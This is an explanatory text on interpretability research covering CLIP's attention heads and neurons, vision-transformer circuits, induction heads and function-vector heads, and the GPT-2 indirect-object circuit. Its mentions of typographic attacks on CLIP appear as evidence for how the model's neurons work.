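InceptionV1 chooses among 1,000 fixed categories. CLIP, a model that OpenAI announced in January 2021, has no fixed categories at all. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each with an accompanying text. The model has two halves: an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder that turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both so that a picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of its own caption, and away from those of other captions. The similarity of image $I$ and text $t$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

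$$\text{sim}(I,t) = \frac{M_{\text{image}}(I)\cdot M_{\text{text}}(t)}{\|M_{\text{image}}(I)\|\;\|M_{\text{text}}(t)\|}$$

To classify a photograph, the user writes a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for each category and picks the one whose vector is most similar to the image's. These text vectors serve the same purpose as the fixed vectors $u_t$ that score tokens in a language model, but anyone can make a new one by writing a sentence. To interpret the model, researchers can compare text with any vector in the shared space, including the small part of the output that comes from a single attention head.

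### Splitting the image vector

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, built a method on this property. They studied versions of CLIP in which the image encoder is a vision transformer. Alongside the picture's patches, it processes one extra position, the class token, which belongs to no patch. After the last layer, a fixed matrix $P$ turns the class token's residual stream into the image vector. Like a logit, the image vector is therefore a sum of contributions from heads and MLP layers, and each head's contribution is in turn a sum over the positions it reads from. Patch $i$ contributes the following through head $h$ of layer $l$:

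$$c_{i,l,h} = P\, A^{l,h}_{0i}\, W_O^{l,h} W_V^{l,h}\, x_i$$

Here $A^{l,h}_{0i}$ is the weight the head gives to patch $i$ when computing its output at the class token (position 0). The researchers treat the normalisation as a constant recorded during the run, as is done for language models.

We can add up these terms in two ways. The table below gives invented values for the dot product of each term with the text vector for "An image of a dog".

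| | Patch showing the dog | Patch of grass | Patch of sky | Head's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Head B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Patch's total | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

The row totals give each head's part in the match with "dog", and the column totals give each patch's part.

Most of the terms had little effect on accuracy. When the researchers replaced the MLP layers' direct contributions to the output with their averages, ViT-L/14, the version they examined most closely, still classified 74.12% of ImageNet correctly, compared with 75.25% before. Averaging the direct contributions of every attention layer except the last four also changed little, so they concentrated on the 64 heads in those four layers. The MLP layers and early heads may still be essential, because the late heads use their outputs.

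### Naming a head by its outputs

To label a head, the researchers wanted a short list of sentences whose text vectors capture how its output varies between images. Their algorithm, TextSpan, picks the sentences one at a time:

1. Run the model on many images and save the head's output for each.
2. Take the dot product of every output with the text vector of every candidate sentence.
3. Choose the sentence whose dot products vary most from image to image.
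4. Remove the chosen sentence's direction $r$ from each output $c$, replacing $c$ with $c - \frac{c\cdot r}{r\cdot r}\,r$. Do the same to the other text vectors and return to step 2.

The algorithm looks for variation because a head that adds the same vector to every image doesn't help tell them apart. Step 4 stops it from choosing near-synonyms, because once it has picked a sentence about red, one about crimson accounts for little of the remaining variation. ChatGPT wrote the 3,498 candidate sentences, including extra ones on themes the researchers had already noticed, such as colours and letters.

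Many of the resulting lists have an obvious theme:

| Head of ViT-L/14 | Theme | Subjects of the first three sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shapes | Semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval |
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colours | Charcoal grey, sepia, white backdrop |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | Six subjects, four people, the number 3 |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Places in the world | Arizona, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro |
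| Layer 21, head 4 | None | Dogs, a bridge, the letter R |

Researchers name each head's theme based on the sentences the algorithm picks, and a single name can hide differences. "Counting", for instance, covers both groups of people and printed numerals. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three reasons why some heads have no theme: the head may have no coherent role, the pool may lack the right sentences, or several heads may have a clear role only when combined.

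When the researchers kept only the part of each late head's output that lies along its 60 chosen sentences, and replaced everything else in the image vector with averages, accuracy was still 72.77%. This is weaker evidence than the image vector's 768 entries suggest. Each head in this model passes what it reads through a value vector of length 64, so its output can vary in only 64 directions, and almost any 60 independent sentences would cover most of them. The stronger evidence is that ChatGPT's sentences did better than common English words and random vectors at every list length from 10 to 60.

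The themes also fit how the heads behave on particular pictures. For one picture, the images most similar to it by the colour head's output showed black-and-white objects, while those most similar by the counting head's output showed two objects. When a head for places produced an output close to "Photo taken in Paris, France", the patches showing the Eiffel Tower were responsible. These examples don't measure how often the themes correctly predict a head's behaviour.

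### Removing the background, finding the object

A better test of the labels is to remove heads and see whether the model changes as the labels imply. The Waterbirds dataset combines photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with backgrounds of water or land. Models tend to rely on the background, so they often misclassify waterbirds on land. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of heads whose sentences concerned locations with averages, without any retraining. The table gives the percentage accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handled worst. The figures for random heads are the best of five attempts.

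| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Ten random heads | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

In ViT-L/14 the labels clearly helped. Removing the location heads raised worst-group accuracy by 25.2 points, compared with 10.0 for the best random choice of heads. The largest model, ViT-H/14, gained only 6.1 points and still got more than half of its worst group wrong. Perhaps more of its background information reaches the output through heads without a clear theme, or by indirect routes that this method doesn't measure.

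Adding up the terms by patch instead of by head gives a heatmap of where in the image the evidence for a sentence comes from. The researchers made heatmaps for the correct class of each image, then used a threshold to separate the object from the background. On 4,276 images with annotated outlines, this classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method. The intersection of the predicted and true regions divided by their union averaged 54.5%, up from 47.5%. Earlier heads move information between patches, so by the last four layers a patch's vector could contain information from anywhere in the image. The scores suggest that much of the information about an object still stays at the patches that show it.

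### Neurons, seen through later heads

Neurons needed a different treatment because their direct contribution to CLIP's output is almost constant from image to image. Ablating one neuron reveals little either, since many neurons carry the same concept and the others make up for the loss. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, therefore measured what a neuron contributes by way of the later attention heads. A neuron $n$ in layer $l$ with activation $p_i$ at patch $i$ adds $p_i\, w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream there. Later heads read that patch and pass a transformed version on to the output. The sum over all these routes is the neuron's second-order effect:

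$$\phi_n(I) = \sum_{l'>l}\;\sum_h \sum_i \underbrace{\big(p_i\, A^{l',h}_{0i}\big)}_{\text{varies with the image}}\;\underbrace{\big(P\,W_O^{l',h} W_V^{l',h}\, w_{\text{out}}\big)}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}$$

The researchers tested this on ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP model with 12 layers. Replacing the second-order effects of all the neurons in layer 9 with their averages cut ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Replacing the neurons' activations themselves, which removes all their effects, cut it only to 52.3%, because later layers run on the altered values and partly compensate. Replacing only the second-order effects edits the finished output, so no later layer can adjust. The 52.3% accuracy therefore measures how well the model does without these neurons, while the drop to 29.6% reflects how much of the output comes through their second-order effects.

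Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for less than 2% of images. A single fixed direction per neuron, scaled for each image, approximated the effect well. Accuracy hardly fell when the researchers replaced the effects with these approximations, although in layer 9 the direction accounted for only 48.2% of the effect's variance.

Because the direction lies in the shared space, the researchers could write it as a weighted sum of text vectors, with negative weights allowed. The texts for neuron 4 of layer 9 included "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent". Those for neuron 2914 included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it has the most effect include both boats and cars. Gandelsman and colleagues count this as a neuron with several meanings, but its other texts mention a stretch limousine and a pinstriped suit, so "luxury" might cover most of the list.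 As with the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, the number of meanings depends on how broadly one defines a concept. The lists shown are also short extracts. It took 128 texts per neuron to approach the model's original accuracy, which is too many to describe a neuron well.

Some predictions based on the texts were correct for new images. To make pictures of dogs that CLIP would classify as deer, the researchers collected words linked to deer through important neurons. A language model used these words in descriptions of scenes with a dog, and an image generator drew the scenes. On average, 22.7 out of 100 pictures fooled CLIP, compared with 3.3 when the words were chosen by text similarity alone. Pictures of ships that CLIP would classify as trucks were harder to make. Only 5.7 out of 100 succeeded, but none of the three comparison methods produced any. The texts evidently contain information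 about what the neurons do, though most of the pictures did not fool CLIP.

The neurons can also be used to outline objects. Averaging the activation maps of the 200 neurons most relevant to a class labelled 78.1% of pixels correctly, slightly more than the 76.5% from the earlier method based on heads.

### One neuron for a photograph, a drawing and a word

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied what CLIP's neurons respond to, using versions with a convolutional image encoder. One neuron in the encoder's last convolutional layer responds to photographs, comics and drawings of spiders and Spider-Man, and to a picture of the written word "spider". By contrast, a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people hardly responds to drawn faces or to text. The researchers called CLIP's neurons multimodal, after neurons in the human brain that respond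 to a photograph, a drawing and the written name of the same celebrity.

They checked a random sample of 50 neurons and judged 76% to be interpretable. Another 18% had several meanings that each made sense, and 6% were uninterpretable. For the neuron that responds most strongly to Donald Trump, they labelled about 650 images from across its range of activation. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. At lower activations, the neuron also responded to associates such as Mike Pence, so the label "Trump" fits its strongest activations better than its weaker ones.

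Goh and colleagues found that when a neuron had several meanings, there were often "suspicious links" between those meanings. One neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The researchers wondered whether such neurons were left over from an early stage of training, when the network could not yet tell the concepts apart. Cammarata, who took part in this study, made a similar idea central to the 2026 reinterpretation of InceptionV1.

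CLIP can recognise some things that do not have a dedicated neuron. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, notes that the model can often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco. The team found no San Francisco neuron and could not neatly break this ability down into concepts such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lies along some direction across many neurons.

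A neuron that responds both to a thing and to its name also makes the classifier easy to fool. The neuron for waste containers responds to the words "trash" and "garbage", so the researchers printed "trash" in eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. CLIP then classified 95.4% of them as waste containers, although the letters changed only about 8% of the pixels. The neuron for piggy banks responds to dollar signs, and printing three dollar signs in the same way made CLIP classify 36.4% of photographs as piggy banks. Handwritten labels on real objects often fooled CLIP too. These attacks are good evidence for the descriptions of the neurons, because the researchers used those descriptions to predict mistakes that nobody had seen.

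### Circuits made of connections

The neurons near the output show where the model combines information about printed words and pictured objects, but not the route by which information about a word reaches them. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for such routes in two vision transformers, a ViT-B trained to classify ImageNet images and a version of CLIP. They treated each attention head and each whole MLP layer as a node, and searched for the connections between nodes that a particular classification depends on.

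Activation patching required a second input that differed from the original photograph only in the object. Because an object spreads over many patches of a photograph, the team used software to cut the object out of a copy and fill the hole with plausible background. Their algorithm tests the connections one at a time, replacing each one's activation with the activation from the copy. If the logit of the correct class barely changes, the connection keeps the copy's activation for the rest of the search. The connections that still carry the original activation at the end form the circuit. Each search used 128 photographs of a single class.

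In the ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections classified photographs of their class almost perfectly. The best rival method, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients instead of testing it, needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. Two features of the test make these results easier to achieve. The photograph and its copy share a background, so connections outside the circuit still carry information about the background. The score also counts only photographs of the circuit's own class, so a zebra circuit that favoured "zebra" for every picture could score well. The team partly addressed this second problem by merging the circuits of two classes. The merged circuit could tell the two classes apart without further training.

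Circuits for similar classes overlapped. The circuits for the two corgi breeds shared many more connections with each other than with the revolver circuit, which was closest to those for rifles. But repeated searches for the same class found somewhat different circuits. The overlap between two searches, measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, was usually between 0.6 and 0.8. Only 34.5% of connections appeared in at least nine out of ten runs, and connections from attention heads were the least stable. Żukowska and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the model, meaning that several overlapping circuits can do the same job. They also acknowledge that small differences early in a search can grow, so some of the variation may come from the search algorithm. Using more photographs per search made the circuits more consistent.

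The team then used its circuits against printed words. For 13 words that reliably fooled CLIP, it found the connections carrying the word's effect. At the start of each connection it measured the average difference $v$ between activations with and without the text, and removed that direction while the model ran:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\right) v$$

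The ReLU restricts the change to activations that point towards the text's effect, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. On images with large printed words, the intervention reduced the share that CLIP classified as the printed word from 39.1% to 2.8%. Accuracy on those images rose from 34.7% to 50.0%, while accuracy on images without text fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing words around the border reduced accuracy on images without text more, by about 7 points. Intervening only in early layers also worked, so the effect of the text seems to follow identifiable routes well before the output.

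Steering along the same number of random connections suppressed the printed words much less. The weapon circuits had a smaller advantage over random connections in a second test, in which CLIP matched harmless images to captions, some with weapon names inserted. Steering with the weapon circuits cut the rate of choosing the altered captions from 11.7% to about 5%, but random connections also cut it to about 9%, so roughly 40% of the improvement did not depend on finding the right circuit.

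### Learned features from edges to abstract ideas

These circuits show little about what happens along a route, because a single node can be an entire MLP layer. Learned features fill in some of the steps. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers, including CLIP, and labelled 6,600 of the resulting features by hand. Features in early layers respond to colours, lines and corners, and those in later layers respond to parts of objects and whole objects. The second layer of one model contains curve detectors for different angles, much like those in InceptionV1. Other features respond to a particular row, column or patch of the picture.

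Circuits of these features had an average faithfulness of 82.3% in CLIP, compared with 32.4% for circuits of raw units. The raw units are single entries of the residual stream, not MLP neurons, so we can't judge from this comparison how readable the neurons are. The method averages each feature over all patches and links one layer to the next without modelling the attention heads. It can therefore show that a curve feature contributes to a wheel feature, but not which head carried the information or where in the picture it came from.

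In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied a similar approach to abstract ideas. They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 abstract words such as "angry" and traced how CLIP and another vision transformer, DINO, recognise them. They used transcoders, which are models that imitate an MLP layer using learned features, only some of which are active at once. Features for colours and simple shapes came first, then those for objects such as fire or a face, and finally those for the abstract idea. Icons containing written words took a separate route through features for text, which fits the finding that steering can block printed words early on.

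Features in this study can get a label more easily than it seems. A language model listed what each icon showed, and a feature could receive only labels from that list. A feature that responds to both red things and circles would be labelled "red" on a red icon without a circle, and the explanation would omit its response to circles. The researchers also intervened on the intermediate features and found that they affect recognition of the abstract idea, which supports the order of the steps more than their exact labels.

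### From a colour head to a recognised zebra

The research on CLIP gives a reasonable account of the last step in processing a photograph of a zebra. Heads in late layers read from the patches that show the animal, and each adds a vector. The sum ends up closer to "A photo of a zebra" than to the other sentences. The research does not explain why the heads read from those patches, because both of Gandelsman's studies take the attention weights as given. Gandelsman and colleagues leave the question of how neurons influence where heads read to later work.

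The labels also don't explain how a head comes to carry colour. A head can only transform what earlier layers have written at a patch, and nobody in these studies traces the colour head's input back to the pixels. In InceptionV1, the weights show that the car neuron responds to windows above wheels, but there is no comparable analysis of the weights for any object in CLIP. The direction for "zebra" that an image is matched against comes from the text encoder, a second transformer that these studies mostly use without explaining how it works.

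If one head carried only texture and another only the kind of animal, they would contribute the same to the final sum for a plain horse beside a striped sofa as for a zebra. If CLIP can tell the two scenes apart, something must have combined the stripes with the horse before that sum, perhaps a neuron in a middle layer that responds only when both are present at the same patch. To find it, researchers would have to trace how neurons affect one another, which the second-order method leaves out.

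## Induction heads: how a small language model continues a repeated phrase

The studies of CLIP took as given which parts of the input each attention head attends to. Researchers have explained this for one kind of head in language models, the induction head, which continues a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in 2021, in small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. Because these models had no MLP neurons, they could trace the computation through the weights from input token to output token.

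### A name in two tokens

Suppose a story contains the invented name Zelwick. It is too rare to have a token of its own, so the model receives it as "Zel" and "wick". The text so far is "Captain Zelwick slept. Then Zel", and the model has to predict the next token. It has never seen the name in training, but two heads in different layers can produce the right answer:

1. At every position, a previous-token head in the first layer reads from the position just before and adds a vector recording which token it found there. The stream at "wick" now also carries the information that "Zel" came before it.
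2. An induction head in the second layer forms its query from the current token, "Zel", and its keys from the vectors that the previous-token head added. The query matches the key at "wick", so the head reads from there and raises the logit of "wick".

The table shows this with invented scores for the induction head at position 7 and the attention weights that softmax gives.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
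|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | (start) | Captain | Zel | wick | slept | . | Then | Zel |
| Recorded previous token | none | (start) | Captain | Zel | wick | slept | . | Then |
| Score | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If reading "wick" with full weight adds 5 to the logit of "wick", the head adds about 4.9 here. That makes "wick" about 130 times as probable as before, relative to any token whose logit the head does not change. Once "wick" is in the text, the same two heads find "slept", the token that followed "wick" the first time, and so on through the phrase.

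If the name had not appeared before, no position would score 7, and the start token would get 74% of the weight. Elhage and colleagues observed that induction heads attend to the start token when there is no match. The vector they read there is small, so they add almost nothing to the output.

### Reading the algorithm from the weights

To see what a head can do in principle, we can multiply its matrices all the way out to tokens. Let $t_i$ be the token at position $i$, written as a list with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. $W_E$ turns it into a vector, and $W_U$ turns the final vector into logits. Leaving out position and normalisation, a head in the first layer has

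$$\text{score}_{ij} = t_i^{\top}\,\big(W_E^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K W_E\big)\,t_j, \qquad \text{effect on logits} = \big(W_U W_O W_V W_E\big)\,t_j$$

Each bracket is a table with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The query-key table gives the score for reading from token $t_j$ when the current token is $t_i$, and the output-value table gives how much reading $t_j$ changes each logit. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

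The query-key table shows why one layer is not enough. At the second "Zel", the score for "wick" depends only on the pair "Zel" and "wick", and would be the same if "wick" had followed some other token. If the name is new to the model, nothing in training would have made that entry large. A single layer can read from the earlier "Zel", but it then copies "Zel" rather than the "wick" that followed.

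One-layer models can copy in a cruder way. Elhage and colleagues found heads that, on seeing "R", read from an earlier " Ralph" (one token when a space comes before it) and predict "alph". This works only for pairs already stored in the weights. It also leads to characteristic mistakes, because the effect of the earlier token on the logits doesn't depend on the current token. A head that reads from "keep" to complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more probable.

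With a second layer, the keys can contain more than the token itself. After a previous-token head with matrices $W_O^{p} W_V^{p}$ has run, the vector at position $j$ is roughly $W_E t_j + W_O^{p} W_V^{p} W_E\, t_{j-1}$. Putting this into the score of a later head gives an extra term:

$$t_i^{\top}\,\big(W_E^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\; W_O^{p} W_V^{p}\, W_E\big)\,t_{j-1}$$

This term compares the current token with the token before position $j$. If the large entries of the table in the bracket are on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same, the head reads from the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output feeds another head's keys. A head's output can also feed a later head's queries (Q-composition) or values (V-composition).

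The explanation therefore predicts that two tables, one for matching and one for copying, map tokens mostly to themselves. To summarise each table, the researchers computed its eigenvalues, which tend to be positive when tokens raise their own entries. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both tables. The measure is imperfect because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits. The heads also behaved as predicted in a test on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. They attended to the token after the previous copy of the current token, even though knowledge of ordinary text could not have helped them.

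Elhage and colleagues later corrected one part of the account. A programming error had hidden some connections between heads, and two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to several recent tokens. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) looked for such connections with a different measure, the overlap between the directions one head writes to and the directions another reads from. In a two-layer model, the only large overlaps involving the later head's keys were between the two previous-token heads and the strongest induction head. They found similar links in GPT-2 small, where induction heads are also part of a circuit for choosing names.

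### A sudden change in training

Larger models have MLP layers, so researchers cannot multiply out their weights in this way. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) therefore defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and it raises that token's logit. This definition does not specify the mechanism, and in GPT-2 they saw signs of a different one, in which an earlier head copies the position of the previous occurrence and the induction head attends to the position after it.

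They wanted to know how much of in-context learning these heads account for. In-context learning is a model's ability to use what is in its input without any change to its weights. They measured it by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\text{in-context learning} = \text{loss at token 50} - \text{loss at token 500}$$

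Across 34 transformers, this number jumped early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. It was below 0.15 before that window and stayed near 0.4 afterwards, so the right token was then typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

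Predictions for single tokens changed as the explanation implies. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" both times it appeared earlier.

Timing alone is weak evidence, especially since most of these models saw the same text in the same order. Later work makes it unlikely that a particular stretch of text set off the change. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with many different settings and found that the number of training tokens before the heads appear is roughly

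$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

where $B$ is the number of passages per update and $C$ is their length in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the heads should appear after about 46 million tokens. Predictions and observations had a correlation of 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and the size of the model made no significant difference.

Whether induction heads formed did depend on how reliable the repetition in the text was. In a set of 60 models trained on artificial text, they never formed if a repeated token had only a 10% chance of being followed by the same token as before, however often tokens recurred. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training samples that contribute most to induction heads are spread evenly throughout training. The heads kept developing even when the experimenters masked 95% of the samples in the window where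 the jump occurs. Training therefore seems to build towards the heads gradually, although they appear suddenly.

### Changing the architecture and removing the heads

Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the formation of the heads. They changed the architecture so that each key mixes in the key of the position before:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

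Training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. This gives a head information that it would otherwise need a previous-token head to get. One-layer models with this change did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that ablating a head in a trained model shows only that the model needs it at that stage. An experiment on the head's formation is needed to show that forming it caused the ability.

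Ablations provided the strongest evidence for fully trained models. In small models without MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads, and removing most other heads even increased it. This can happen because in-context learning is measured as the difference between two losses. If removing a head makes ordinary prediction worse, copying from the context can reduce the loss by more.

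For small models with MLP layers, Olsson and colleagues considered their ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning. They did no ablations on their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, though they did find some striking examples. One head in the largest model met the definition of an induction head and also matched words across English, French and German. Another, given lines of labelled word pairs, put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, so for "January bird" it attended to "April fish" rather than "grey bird". But a few chosen heads can't show how much of in-context learning such heads account for. Larger models also have room for other combinations of heads, which could have formed during the same period of training.

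Another reason for caution is that the measure, the difference between tokens 50 and 500, barely reflects how much better large models are at picking up a task from examples. A two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters both scored about 0.4.

### Heads that carry the task

Most people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where the input contains a few worked examples. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model should answer "slow". Copying from the input cannot produce this answer, because "slow" does not appear in it.

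Some heads carry a compressed description of the task instead. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) defines this description, the function vector, as the sum of these heads' outputs at the last token:

$$v = \sum_{a \in F} h^{a}_{\text{last}}$$

Here $F$ is the set of function-vector heads. If researchers add a multiple of $v$ to the stream on a prompt with no examples, such as "fast:" alone, the model can still perform the task. To find the heads, they shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer shows the task. They then replace one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers.

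In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score did not overlap with the top 2% by function-vector score. The scores were still correlated, with function-vector heads typically around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Earlier ablations of induction heads had therefore removed some function-vector heads as well. To separate the effects, they ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse.

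In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it a great deal. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head reduced accuracy by about the same amount. On the earlier measure, the difference between two losses, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed in larger models.

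The comparison somewhat favours the function-vector heads, because researchers select them by their effect on few-shot answers but select induction heads by where they attend on random text. Yin and Steinhardt did use separate tasks for selection and testing, which rules out heads that merely suit the selection tasks. But leaving the top function-vector heads intact also leaves intact any of them that perform induction. The result therefore shows that few-shot tasks largely don't need the heads that only do induction, but it doesn't show how much induction contributes inside the heads that do both.

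The training history suggests that induction heads may contribute to few-shot learning. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared. Many function-vector heads started out with high induction scores that later fell, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads help the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. This conjecture doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores.

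### Newer evidence from larger models

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations in three models with about 3 billion parameters and found the same split between the two measures. They also found that the harm from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off after the early tokens, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing through the passage. This helps explain the split, because a head that helps equally at tokens 50 and 500 does not affect the difference between them, however useful it is.

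The balance also depended on how the model was built. One of the three started training with four layers and grew by duplicating layers, and another ran one block of layers twice. Both relied more on induction heads than the standard model did, both for few-shot tasks and for predicting later tokens. In the model that grew, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two early ones.

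A head's job can also change during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads through the training of three models with about a billion active parameters each. The heads that first did induction overlapped with the final set by only about a third. Some of the early heads came to attend mostly to the first token, and removing them no longer mattered. Others came to attend to earlier copies of the current token, and removing them still damaged the model's copying. A search based on attention patterns can therefore miss heads that induction depends on, which is another reason to be careful with ablations that choose heads this way.

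A language model forms fewer induction heads when another part of it can copy. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models with 1.7 billion parameters a built-in component for copying from the context. These models formed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and were better at repeating random sequences.

Large models also have more than one way to repeat a phrase. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found concept heads, which copy whole words or concepts, alongside token heads, which copy single tokens, and showed that the two work independently. The concept heads handle tasks such as translating a word. When the researchers ablated the token heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. The models needed the token heads to copy meaningless strings of tokens, which can't be paraphrased.

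## GPT-2 small: choosing the right name in a sentence

GPT-2 small usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model has to choose the right one of two names that have already appeared, which an induction head cannot do by repeating whatever followed the current word last time. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this choice to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and described what each group of heads does. Many other researchers have since tested their explanation.

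In sentences of this kind, "Mary" is the indirect object and "John", who appears twice, is the subject. The researchers filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

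A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any name that appears twice, and giving the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that the 26 heads carry out this procedure.

### Path patching

The researchers started at the output and worked backwards, looking at each step for the heads that feed the ones they had already found. To do this, they devised path patching, which tests only the direct connection from one head (the sender) to a receiver. The receiver can be the final logits, or the query, key or value input of a later head.

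The method needs a second version of each sentence in which three unrelated names replace the original ones, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name is the right answer.

1. Run the model on both versions and save all the activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence again. Give the sender its activation from the three-name version, and hold every other head at its original activation so that the change cannot travel through other heads. The MLP layers recompute as usual. Record the input that now arrives at the receiver.
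3. Run the original sentence once more and overwrite only the receiver's input with the recorded one. Everything after the receiver computes normally.
4. Measure how far the logit difference has fallen. A large fall means that the model relies on this connection.

With the final logits as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect, and three of them raised the logit difference. The researchers then used the queries of those three heads as the receiver and found four more heads. They next looked for what feeds the values of those four, and continued this way back to the first layers. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used path patching on CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times larger, to find the heads that track which object is in which box.

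### The seven groups

The table lists the circuit in roughly the order the model runs it. In "9.6", 9 is the layer and 6 is the head, both counted from zero.

| Group | Heads | Active at | Reads mainly from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Word after the first "John" | First "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Word after the first "John" |
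| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Varies |

**Duplicate-token heads** detect the repeated name. At the second "John", they attend to the first and output its position. The two main heads in this group also attend to an earlier copy of the current token in sequences of random tokens.

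**Previous-token heads** and **induction heads** get the same information less directly. They work together as they do in a repeated phrase, so at the second "John" an induction head reads from "went", the word after the first "John". Here, however, later heads use its output both to tell that "John" is a repeat and as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction head produces this pointer.

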